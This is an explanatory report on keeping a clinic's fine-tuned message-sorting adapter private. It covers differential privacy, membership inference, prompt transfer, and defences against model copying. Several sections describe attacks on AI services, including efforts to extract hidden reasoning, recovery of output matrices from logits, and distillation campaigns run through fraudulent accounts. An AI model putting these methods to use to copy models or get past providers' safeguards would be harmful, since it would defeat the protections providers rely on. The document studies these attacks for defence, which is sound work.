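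The main attack was RMIA, with a single reference model: another adapter, trained in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. These are the average AUCs on Pythia 1B, the model with the fullest results:

| Method | Trained numbers | Data unlike the Pile: no DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Data like the Pile: no DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 130 million | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
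| LoRA | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Last layer only | 100 million | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Average | | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Without differential privacy, the attack was almost perfect. At ε = 8, it was much less successful but still well above chance for every method.

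Data that resembled the Pile leaked slightly more at ε = 8, with an average AUC of 0.78 against 0.73. Books that the base model had already seen leaked no more than new books from the same source (0.76 and 0.77), so Marek and colleagues conclude that leakage depends on similarity to the Pile rather than on duplication. Owners therefore face a trade-off, because they usually want a base model trained on text like theirs.

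The evidence for this effect is weaker than the averages suggest. On Pythia 1B, the effect comes almost entirely from prefix tuning. Without prefix tuning, the average is slightly lower on familiar data (0.74) than on unfamiliar data (0.76). The overall average rises with similarity in all five Pythia models but falls in GPT-Neo 1.3B, from 0.84 to 0.81. The clinic should therefore not assume that unusual messages are safe, or choose a worse base model just because its training data was different.

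No method was safest in every setting. LoRA gave the most consistent protection on Pythia 1B. When models adapted to code predicted new code equally well, the attack scored 0.60 on LoRA and 0.83 on full fine-tuning. But on Pythia 1.4B with familiar data, LoRA's AUC at ε = 8 was 0.98, while prefix tuning's was 0.68.

Some of LoRA's advantage exists without added noise. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), an attack with a 1 per cent false positive rate detected 99.0 per cent of the training records of a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model, but 17.6 per cent when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA. *JUMP* (2026) found that larger adapters leaked more in diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right. A small adapter is a sensible starting point, but detecting 17.6 per cent of a clinic's training records would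 still be a serious breach.

#### Extraction and prefix tuning

To test extraction, Marek and colleagues added random strings to the start of 1 per cent of the training records and measured the strings' exposure. The highest possible exposure in this test was 8 bits, and chance would give about 1.4. On familiar data without differential privacy, exposure was 7.41 bits with prefix tuning, 5.98 with full fine-tuning, 3.03 with LoRA and 2.26 when only the last layer was trained. With differential privacy at ε = 8, it was between 1.54 and 1.63 bits for all four methods.

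Prefix tuning's poor result is therefore a reason for caution when training without noise. Marek and colleagues call it the most vulnerable method in their results but the least vulnerable to extraction in their discussion. Their measurements contradict the second claim. It is unclear why prefix tuning did so badly. The number of trained values can't be the whole explanation, because tuning the last layer involved nearly as many and led to the least memorisation.

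#### Results that exceed the mathematical limit

Marek and colleagues conclude that practical protection needs a very strict guarantee, such as an ε below 0.1. However, their results at ε = 0.1 don't fit the guarantee. The AUC should average at most about 0.525, but full fine-tuning on code scored 0.80. Its exposure on familiar data was also higher at ε = 0.1 (3.74) than at ε = 8 (1.56), although a stricter guarantee should reduce it.

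Leakage from training with correct privacy accounting cannot fully explain the result. The reference adapter may have contributed. If it had trained on the records that the test counted as outsiders, it would predict them unusually well, and comparing it with the target could separate the two groups even if the target had memorised nothing. The two groups might also have differed in content. The search for good training settings is a third possible cause, because it can reveal information about the data that the stated ε does not account for.

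The attack did much worse when it used the public base model as its reference instead of a similar adapter. On Pythia 1B at ε = 8, it scored 0.51 on unfamiliar data and 0.55 on familiar data, and at ε = 0.1 it scored 0.51 on both. In the study of diffusion language models that recommended LoRA for memory reasons, private training at ε = 0.01 reduced an attack's AUC from 0.850 to 0.497, as the theory predicts. The benchmark gives good reason to distrust ε = 8 as a guarantee against well-prepared attackers, but it doesn't establish that protection requires an ε below 0.1.

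### Open and closed models

An owner can run DP-SGD on an open model without showing the data to anyone else. Only the provider of a closed model has its weights, so the owner has to use prompts and send text to the provider. In 2024, Hanke and colleagues compared what these two routes revealed, how accurate they were and what they cost.

All four methods for closed models revealed users' queries to the provider. Three also revealed much of the training data, as PATE does through its teacher prompts, though one of the three had a variant that avoided this with a local open model. The fourth method, DP-OPT, generated a private prompt on a local open model and sent the provider that prompt instead of the training data. But an owner who can run an open model could adapt it directly and reveal nothing to a provider.

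Hanke and colleagues measured accuracy on four text-sorting tasks: film reviews by sentiment, short phrases by sentiment, questions by type, and messages by whether they concerned a disaster. The costs include 10,000 queries at 2024 prices.

| Method | Model | ε | Average accuracy, % | Cost, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with DP-SGD | Vicuna 7B (open) | 8 | 90.3 | 14.58 |
| LoRA with DP-SGD | RoBERTa Large (open) | 8 | 89.3 | 3.85 |
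| PromptPATE | Claude 2.1 (closed) | under 0.3 | 84.5 | 53.60 |
| DP-OPT | GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | 8 | 81.4 | 8.10 |
| Prompt with no private data | GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | 0 | 76.3 | 6.00 |
| DP-ICL | GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 8 | 68.2 | 138.00 |

RoBERTa Large, with 355 million weights, beat models hundreds of times its size. A small open model also scored higher than DP-ICL on GPT-3 Davinci at summarising chats, with 39.1 against 31.8 on a measure of overlap with human summaries. The small model cost less than 5 dollars, compared with 666 dollars for DP-ICL.

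Parts of this comparison favour the open models. The GPT-4 Turbo interface returned only 20 token probabilities, which might not include the correct class, so DP-ICL got only 16.2 per cent on question types. PromptPATE on Claude also had a much stricter privacy guarantee than the open adapters above it in the table. The comparison at matching values of ε used GPT-3 Babbage, a much weaker closed model, and PromptPATE still won on one of the four tasks when ε was below 0.6.

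Later work supports the privacy argument. Marek and colleagues noted in 2026 that commercial interfaces for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini still don't offer gradient-based training with differential privacy. A closed model's provider also still receives users' queries unless a separate protection hides them. The accuracy and cost figures are out of date, since both kinds of model have improved greatly and prices have changed. Current closed models may do some of these tasks well enough from a written description, without any private records.

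### Training a private prompt for someone else's model

An owner who wants to use a provider's large model can at least avoid sending the provider the training data. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called POST, which has three steps.

1. The provider compresses its large model into a small one by distillation and gives the small one to the owner. For Llama 2 7B, this meant going from 32 layers to 2.
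2. The owner trains a soft prompt on the small model using the private data, with DP-SGD if the prompt itself must not reveal records, and sends the finished prompt to the provider.
3. The provider trains a new soft prompt for the large model, using public data and the owner's prompt as a guide.

The third step is necessary because soft prompts fit the model they were trained on. Applied directly to the large model, the small model's prompt usually made it less accurate than it was with no prompt. The provider therefore minimises

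L = (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. L₁ measures how far the large model's predictions with the new prompt are from the small model's predictions with the private prompt. L₂ compares the changes that the two prompts make to their models' predictions. If the small model is weak, imitating its answers would hold the large one back, so the provider gives more weight to L₂.

The table shows accuracy on Llama 2 7B at ε = 8, using the better of two public datasets for each transfer:

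| Task | Large model, no prompt | Small model, private prompt | Prompt moved without step 3 | POST | Private prompt trained on the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 78.67 | 70.99 | 53.55 | 89.91 | 90.60 |
| Tweets | 44.50 | 48.16 | 41.65 | 59.55 | 62.40 |
| News topics | 76.57 | 64.43 | 64.73 | 82.60 | 83.73 |
| Opinion phrases (MPQA) | 53.11 | 68.87 | 33.28 | 80.17 | 85.95 |

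POST came within 1 to 6 points of training directly on the large model, which would have required giving the provider the data. Results depended on the choice of public data. On opinion phrases, the other public dataset gave only 68.88 per cent, no better than the small model, and a provider without the private data can't test which dataset is best. Results were also weaker when the model had to write out an answer. Without differential privacy, POST extracted directors' names from film descriptions with 75.66 per cent accuracy, against 92.28 per cent for a prompt trained on the large model.

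Distillation seems to be important for the transfer. Wang and colleagues trained another two-layer model of the same design without distilling it from Llama 2. On tweets, prompts worked about equally well on the two small models, but after transfer, accuracy was 61.15 per cent for prompts from the distilled model and 45.65 per cent for prompts from the other.

Even if the data stays local, the provider can run a membership attack because it has both the finished prompt and the small model. Wang and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, using the likelihood ratio attack with eight reference models. For film reviews, the AUC was 0.5610 without differential privacy and 0.5258 at ε = 8. The attack was weak even without differential privacy, and the test did not cover Llama 2.

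POST answers part of the 2024 case for open models, since the provider never receives the training records. But it needs the provider's cooperation, and the provider still receives users' queries. The experiments used open models in the provider's role, so they don't show whether a commercial provider would offer such a service. The comparison, POST and the 2026 benchmark share several authors, including Boenisch, so none of them is a fully independent check on the others.

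### The clinic's choices

The clinic has to decide what counts as one record before it chooses an ε. The benchmark protected chunks of 256 tokens. A guarantee for each message is weak for a patient who wrote often. By the definition, removing 12 messages one after another multiplies the limit by e^ε 12 times, so ε = 1 for a message becomes ε = 12 for a patient who wrote 12. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that how often personal data recurs affects how much a model memorises during fine-tuning.

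The clinic should therefore apply the privacy guarantee to each patient rather than to each message. It could keep only one message from each patient, which is simple but throws away data. Or it could treat all of a patient's messages as one record, combining their gradients before clipping. Before training, the clinic should also remove any number or name that appears in many patients' messages.

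The right ε depends on who will have access. If the neighbouring practice sees only class names, the clinic might accept an ε above 1 and rely partly on its audit, because it can withdraw the sorter if a better attack appears. If the clinic publishes the file, which it can't recall, it should aim for an ε of about 1 for each patient, so that the mathematical limit itself gives useful protection.

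The audit can also catch mistakes in the private training. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model to write canaries that resemble the private data, with its sampling set to produce unusual text. Suppose the clinic plants 1,000 of these, each as a separate patient. At ε = 1, an attack with a 1 per cent false positive rate should identify at most about 27 of them on average. If it identifies 60, the code or the privacy accounting is probably wrong. The clinic should also choose its training settings using invented or public messages, so that the search doesn't add privacy loss that the accounting leaves out.

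The clinic's best option is probably to train LoRA with DP-SGD on an open model, using its own machines. The closest published task is sorting questions into six types, with 5,400 training examples. In Hanke and colleagues' tests at ε = 8, Llama 3 8B with LoRA reached 96.8 per cent accuracy on this task. On RoBERTa Large, LoRA reached 93.9 per cent and a soft prompt 54.5 per cent. These guarantees covered single examples, so protecting whole patients at ε = 1 would need more noise and might reduce accuracy noticeably more.

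The clinic can only find out how much differential privacy lowers its adapter's score by measuring it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, soft prompts trained directly on Llama 2 7B at ε = 8 scored between 4 and 10 percentage points lower than those trained without differential privacy. The clinic should compare its private adapter with an ordinary one, and also with a written prompt that uses no patient data. Suppose the private adapter scores 89 per cent, the ordinary one 91 and the written prompt 84. Private training then loses 2 points but keeps 5 of the 7 that the patients' messages added. If the private adapter scores only 85, the clinic might as well use the written prompt and leave the messages out.

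As in the copying test, the clinic should report results for urgent messages separately. Few records train the adapter to recognise them, and clipping limits how much each record can contribute, so private training could make the sorter miss many more of them. If it did, patients would be worse off overall, even with a very strong privacy guarantee.

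## Limiting and monitoring what a served model gives away

A competitor can copy even a privately trained sorter by querying it. To make this harder, the clinic can control who opens an account, how many messages each account sends and how much each answer contains. It can also monitor traffic for signs of copying, or alter the answers so that a copier learns less from them. Most of the evidence on these controls is about large general models, and some of it applies poorly to a five-class sorter.

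### Accounts and query limits

An owner can check who a customer is before giving them access and limit how many queries each account may send. The limit achieves little without the check, because a copier who reaches the limit can open another account.

Major providers have faced this problem on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude model (Maldonado, *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*). That is about 670 per account. Anthropic blamed three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*).

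Other campaigns seem to have sent only a few requests per account each day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract its models' hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July 2026, or about two per user per day. It also reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot sent it almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or between five and six per account per day.

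In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. The requests allegedly came both directly and through cloud companies, resellers and proxy services, and a provider can't check a customer whose identity a reseller hides. These accusations come from parties with a stake in the matter, and Moonshot has denied that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The warning's account figures are better evidence of how copiers spread their queries than of how much their models gained.

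A narrow classifier is harder to defend than a general model because a copier needs so few answers. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are 1,600 times the 10,000 queries that might be enough to copy the clinic's sorter. Spread over 100 accounts and 30 days, those queries come to

10,000 / (100 × 30) ≈ 3.3 per account per day.

An honest practice that receives 40 messages a day sends twelve times as many. If the clinic limited each account to 80 messages a day, a copier with one account would need 125 days to send 10,000 messages, but one with 100 accounts would need less than two days. An honest customer who wanted to sort a backlog of 10,000 messages would have to wait just as long as the copier with one account, unless the clinic made an exception.

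The clinic can check its customers more easily than OpenAI can, because it might have only 20, all medical practices that it can look up in a public register and telephone. Inventing 100 practices that pass this check would be difficult, so identity checks are probably the clinic's best control against outsiders. They would not stop the neighbouring practice, because it is a real customer.

Limits may also do little to reduce the quality of a copy, since more queries did not reliably help in the October 2026 copying benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Of the four methods behind that result, SODA first copies the service's answers, then trains the copy to prefer those answers to its own. QEDKS starts with a few seed questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups. Each cell gives the copy's accuracy, then the similarity of its free-text answers to the original's:

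| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard copying | 60.7%, 0.343 | 61.1%, 0.337 | 60.5%, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9%, 0.344 | 61.1%, 0.338 | 61.4%, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7%, 0.337 | 61.1%, 0.073 | 56.3%, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9%, 0.350 | 59.1%, 0.349 | 57.7%, 0.350 |

At 10,000 queries, standard copying also produced a more repetitive model. About 46 per cent of the four-word runs in its answers were repeats, up from 12 per cent. Liu and colleagues tested two further methods, LoRD and GAD, only at 1,000 queries. GAD trains the copy to produce answers that another model cannot distinguish from the service's. It had the lowest accuracy of the six methods, at 55.8 per cent, and more than half of the four-word runs in its copy's answers were repeats.

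A limit of 100 queries would have given little protection here, but it should help more when the answers contain something the base model lacks, as the nurses' sorting does.

### What each answer contains

A language model's last step multiplies an internal vector h by a fixed output matrix E to get one logit for every token. In the clinic's base model, h has 4,096 numbers and E has about 128,000 rows, so every list of logits is a combination of the 4,096 columns of E. An outsider who collects more than 4,096 complete lists can find the model's width by counting how many of them are linearly independent. The outsider can also recover E up to an unknown invertible matrix, like the R that prevents exact recovery of a LoRA adapter's factors.

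In 2024, Carlini and others used this to recover part of several production models. They obtained the whole output matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars, and worked out the width of GPT-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's interface did not return complete lists of logits, but it let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the highest resulting probabilities, which was enough to reconstruct the full list. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

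The clinic doesn't need to hide E, because anyone can download it with the base model. But it should never return complete logits, because someone who knows E can use them to solve for h. They would then get 4,096 numbers about the adapted model's internal state for each message, instead of one class name.

Returning fewer or rounder numbers limits what a copier can learn from each answer. If a service has N possible answers, one answer carries at most log₂ N bits:

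| What the sorter returns | Possible answers | Upper limit per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Class name and its probability, to two decimal places | about 400 | 8.7 bits |
| All five probabilities, to one decimal place | 1,001 | 10.0 bits |
| All five probabilities, to two decimal places | about 4.6 million | 22.1 bits |

The real amounts are lower, because the sorter will give most messages a probability close to 1 for one class. Rounding removes most of the detail from the probabilities for those easy messages. It removes less for the doubtful ones, and a copier learns the most from these about the boundaries between classes.

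Returning only class names, the strictest setting, still gives away enough to copy the adapter. Ten thousand class names carry at most about 3 kilobytes of information, while the adapter takes up 14 megabytes, but the copier already has the base model and needs to learn only the nurses' rules. In the experiments described earlier, this setting stopped outsiders from inferring an adapter's structure but only modestly reduced the accuracy of copies built on the same base.

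Withholding probabilities also prevents honest customers from identifying the messages that the sorter classifies with low confidence, which a practice might want a person to read. The clinic could apply a confidence threshold itself and return "needs a person" as a sixth answer. This would raise the limit only to 2.6 bits, but it would show a copier which messages fall below the threshold, so the clinic should repeat its copying test before offering this option.

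*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar difference in access. Developers who distil a model with permission may train on its internal probabilities or activations, while adversaries often have only covert or indirect access.

#### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is good training material, so providers usually hide it and return only a summary with the final answer.

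In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported tests with automated attackers that adapted their methods as they went. The attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

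OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, added classifiers that check both the request and the reply, and tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the interface discards the reasoning that followed it, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*.

The reduction is large, but OpenAI ran the test itself, with six attacker models, and changed both the model and its safeguards between the two measurements. Attackers who send many requests can also recover some reasoning even at a low success rate. At 0.2 per cent, the 16,000 requests in July would have recovered about 32 pieces of reasoning, compared with 8,640 at 54 per cent.

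The test also doesn't measure copying from the answers that customers are meant to see. OpenAI studied this separately by training two copies of one student model on another model's work. The first copy was trained on the exact reasoning, and the second only on what a customer sees, including summaries. The first usually did better on cybersecurity tests after fine-tuning. After further training, the first did better at the largest computing budget tested, but the second did better at smaller ones, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

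Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, also found that summaries give a lot away. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Javaheri and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B on a larger model's solutions to maths problems, then applied reinforcement learning. In one version, the copier saw only summaries of the solutions and had a weak model expand them into full ones. The table shows accuracy on three sets of problems, of which GSM8K is the easiest:

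| Training | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full solutions, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

On the two harder sets, the summaries were about as useful as the full solutions. On GSM8K, they left the copy worse than it would have been without copying, although a second round of training on harder problems closed the gap. When the weak model wrote solutions without the summaries, the copy gained nothing on the harder problems, so the useful information came from the summaries. Javaheri and colleagues got similar results when they copied from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They tested only mathematics, and no copy in these reinforcement learning experiments had more than about 3 billion weights.

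Providers could shorten their summaries further, but people who need the steps of a proof or a diagnosis would get worse service. The clinic can avoid this problem because practices need only a class name. If the clinic later moves to a model that also outputs explanations, it should keep them inside its own system.

### Spotting copying in the traffic

Liu and colleagues tested three programs designed to detect copying from the queries alone. Each turns queries into vectors that represent their meaning and analyses them in groups of 50. PRADA raises an alarm when the pattern of successive queries differs from that of ordinary users. SEAT counts the pairs of queries that are unusually similar. MMD measures how far the whole group is from known ordinary traffic.

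For these tests of defences, the benchmark used Qwen2.5-72B as the service and Qwen2.5-7B as the copier's model. Liu and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using 800 ordinary queries, then tested the programs on 200 other ordinary queries and on 1,000 queries from each of two copying methods:

| Program | Standard copying detected | QEDKS detected | False alarms on ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
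| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

QEDKS built nearly all its queries from templates and follow-up questions, and two of the programs detected every group of these queries. Standard copying took its queries from a pool made up mostly of real people's conversations, and no program detected more than one group in 20. Messages that a practice forwards from its own patients would look even more ordinary.

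The false alarm rates come from only four groups of ordinary queries, so 25 per cent means one group. A program that raises no alarm on four groups could still raise false alarms on around half of all ordinary groups. Liu and colleagues set the MMD and PRADA thresholds so that about 5 per cent of ordinary groups should exceed them. At that rate, if 20 practices each sent the clinic 200 messages a week, the clinic would examine 80 groups and get about four false alarms a week, and someone would have to look into each one.

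Detectors that check one account at a time can also miss someone who copies a model through many accounts, because each account can look like an ordinary customer's. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of PRADA and two newer detectors in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*.

Providers have had more success when they could link accounts by a distinctive pattern. In July, OpenAI started with users who had sent one type of extraction request and traced related prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The company banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and tightened its sign-up controls. The activity began on 1 July and peaked on 25 July, and OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. By November, it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands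 of accounts a week.

The US agencies recommend watching for accounts whose usage is high for their subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they see. These signs help detect campaigns that need millions of answers. A copier who sends the clinic three patient messages a day from each account would show none of them, and the messages would contain no odd wording to link the accounts.

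Javaheri and colleagues consider detecting extraction attempts across groups of related queries an important research area. They think providers mostly manage it only after the fact, because attackers work from many accounts and places. They find it more practical to refuse a whole subject, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity with Claude Fable 5. This refusal reportedly foiled one attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. The clinic can't do this because its sorter handles only one subject.

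### Altering answers to make them worse training data

Anti-distillation methods change a served model's answers so that people can still use them but another model trained on them learns less. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced one of the best-known methods. Before the service picks each token, the method uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate how much training on each candidate token would harm the copy. It multiplies this estimate by a strength λ and adds the result to the candidate's score. A larger λ makes the answers less useful for training a copy, but also makes them worse for ordinary users.

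*Antidistillation Sampling* reports that student models learned much less from a service using its method than from one using ordinary sampling with the same accuracy on maths problems. In a talk on the paper, a speaker described a setting at which the service still got 80 per cent of problems right while the student's accuracy fell from 62 to about 45 per cent. Most of the service's solutions looked reasonable, but some solutions to problems about schoolchildren's money contained fragments of computer code.

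Javaheri and colleagues tested what happens when the copier continues with reinforcement learning. They set the method at strengths that cut the service's own accuracy by 10, 30 or 86 per cent of its normal level. The table shows the copies' average accuracy on the same three sets of maths problems, before and after reinforcement learning (RL):

| Answers used for copying | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | After RL | Llama 3.2 3B, before RL | After RL |
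|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Service 10% worse | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Service 30% worse | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Service 86% worse | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

For the Qwen model, reinforcement learning removed the effect of the defence's two milder settings. This is weaker evidence against the defence than it seems, because copying gave almost no average benefit for the defence to remove. The model averaged 40.3 per cent without copying and 40.6 per cent after copying unaltered answers. Copying helped more on the harder Minerva problems, where unaltered answers raised the score from 36.9 to 39.4 per cent and mildly altered answers were just as useful.

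The defence held on the Llama model. Copying unaltered answers raised the final score from 24.3 to 27.9 per cent, while copying altered answers left the model with a lower score than reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the copier may simply have had a worse teacher. Their title therefore overstates their results, but the defence clearly made the service worse for honest users in both experiments. On the Llama model, weaker settings that reduced the service's accuracy by less than 10 per cent did not noticeably hurt the copy, even before reinforcement learning.

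Nobody has shown that someone who copied the clinic's sorter could repair the copy in the same way. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but a nurse would have to check whether a message was urgent. A rival practice could have its own nurses do some of this checking, though that would use up part of what it saved by copying.

Liu and colleagues compared the same method with two others, without any reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. DOGe trains the service's final layer to give misleading lessons, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each answer before the customer sees it. These are the copies' accuracies after 1,000 queries:

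| Copying method | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard copying | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

Only one of the nine combinations reduced the copy's accuracy by more than about a point, and two copies became slightly more accurate. Antidistillation sampling worked against QEDKS but not against SODA, so an owner who tested it against only one method could easily misjudge it. The benchmark didn't test the defences against LoRD, GAD or Model Leeching, and it didn't measure how much worse the altered answers were for honest users.

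The US agencies nevertheless advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. Other customers still get unaltered responses, but the approach depends on accurate detection. A customer who is wrongly suspected gets bad answers without knowing it, and at the clinic those answers would be about patients.

#### Newer methods with a lower claimed cost

Diao and colleagues' method, LADS, changes only the random numbers used to choose the model's words. The service derives these numbers from the meaning of the query and how many similar queries the account has already sent. A single account gets answers exactly as varied as before. But if 50 accounts each send their first question on the same topic, the service uses the same random numbers for all of them, so someone using those accounts to copy the model gets much less variety.

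In the simplest version of LADS, which ignores the query, the t-th request from every account gets the same output. If K accounts each send T queries, the upper bound on the gap between a copy's performance in training and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), but under this version it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. A copier who sends 100 queries from each of 100 accounts therefore gets only 100 different outputs from 10,000 queries, and the bound is ten times as large as it would be without LADS. In the full version, how much the copier loses depends on how wide a range of queries the task allows.

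Diao and colleagues tested LADS on images, maths and code, with Qwen3.5-397B as the service for the text tasks and three models of 7 to 8 billion weights as students. They report that the students performed substantially worse. The method targets copiers who divide one task among many accounts, so it does not protect against a patient copier with a single account. Their claim that honest users lose nothing also assumes that each user has one account. A company whose staff use separate accounts would get less varied answers too.

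*The Distillation Game*, another proposal from 2026, describes Product-of-Experts, a method that takes little compute. As the service writes, it combines its own predictions with those of a stand-in for the student. The paper tests defences against students that adapt by giving more weight to the most useful examples, a harder test than most earlier work used. Javaheri and colleagues list the paper among the studies that did not add reinforcement learning after copying.

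None of these methods suits the clinic. Anti-distillation relies on a long answer having many equally good wordings, but the clinic's sorter returns one of five names, which is either right or wrong. LADS doesn't apply either, because the sorter always returns its most probable class and uses no random numbers. If the clinic deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of messages at random, practices would see every error, while a copier who trained on thousands of similar messages could largely average the errors out.

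### Marks meant to survive copying

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to recognise a copy afterwards. Liu and colleagues tested three methods that plant a faint statistical pattern in the answers, which should then reappear in a model trained on them. (Marks that an owner puts in an adapter's own weights work differently.)

Two of the methods, ADFP and GINSEW, left no usable trace in any of the copies. The third, Radioactivity, gives the probability that a pattern as strong as the one observed would appear by chance. This probability was about 2.5 in 100 million for a QEDKS copy trained on marked answers and 2.6 in 100 million for a QEDKS copy trained on unmarked answers. An owner who trusted this test would therefore accuse someone whose model was not trained on marked answers.

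DuFFin compares how two models answer 508 multiple-choice questions, without planting anything. The three copies agreed with the service on 25 to 47 per cent of them. A model from the same family that was not trained on the service's answers agreed on 70.5 per cent. Across the three copies and four other models, the area under the ROC curve was 0.167, much worse than guessing.

Liu and colleagues also had a copier paraphrase or translate the answers before training on them. The marks had not clearly survived ordinary copying, so this experiment can't show whether rewording would remove a mark that had. Translation lowered the copies' accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, and paraphrasing lowered it by up to 4.

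A class name is too short to carry such a pattern. The clinic could set wrong answers for a few invented messages and check whether a suspected copy repeats them, but a copier would receive those answers only by happening to send the same messages.

### The clinic's settings

The clinic can use what it knows about its customers to set alarms that a general provider could not. For example, every account should belong to a whole practice, so an account that sends only three messages a day is suspicious.

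| Setting | Alarm | Cost to honest practices |
|---|---|---|
| One account per practice, opened after a check of the public register and a phone call | Two applications share a payment card, network or phone number | A few days' wait |
| Daily limit of twice the practice's usual number, so 80 for a practice that receives 40 | The account reaches its limit three days in a row | Backlogs need the clinic's approval |
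| Expected minimum of 10 messages per working day | The account stays below it for a month | Very small practices need an exception |
| Class names only, with no probabilities or explanations | The model produces anything except a class name, which the portal blocks | No way to pick out doubtful messages |
| Weekly count of messages sorted as urgent | 15 or more in 200 | A phone call |
| Comparison of longer messages across practices | Several nearly identical messages arrive from different practices | The clinic must keep some record of patients' messages |

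The clinic counts urgent messages because a copier has a reason to send more of them than a real practice would, to learn how the sorter handles a rare class. If 3 per cent of messages are normally urgent, the clinic expects about 6 among the 200 a practice sends in a week. Chance alone would produce 15 or more in about 0.1 per cent of weeks, so with the alarm set at 15, 20 practices would cause roughly one false alarm a year. A flu outbreak would cause more false alarms. The clinic should also count urgent messages across all recently opened accounts together, since a copier could use several accounts and keep each one below the threshold.

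Comparing messages across practices creates a new store of sensitive text. The clinic can keep compact fingerprints of the messages instead of their text and delete the fingerprints after 30 days. Someone who obtains a fingerprint can still check whether a known message was sent, so the clinic has to protect this store as carefully as its training data.

When an alarm goes off, the clinic should call the practice and, if necessary, suspend the account. It should not quietly change the answers. Before relying on these alarms, the clinic should pay someone to try to copy the sorter without setting them off, and record how many answers that person collects.

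The neighbouring practice could save a year of answers from its normal use without triggering an alarm. The clinic's only protections against this are its price and its contract.

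## Hiding an adaptation from hosts, devices and training partners

Account checks, limits and alarms work only against people who query the sorter. To keep the adapter from a cloud host, a phone's owner or a training partner, the clinic has to protect it while it is in use.

### What a cloud host can read

Encryption protects an adapter in storage and in transit, but to process a message, ordinary servers multiply numbers from the message by numbers from the adapter with both unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that prompts, answers and model weights are all unencrypted in the host's memory during normal operation. The host's operating system can read them, and so can its hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several customers.

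On ordinary cloud hardware, the clinic therefore depends on the host's promises. Before uploading the adapter, it should look for answers to these questions in the host's own terms:

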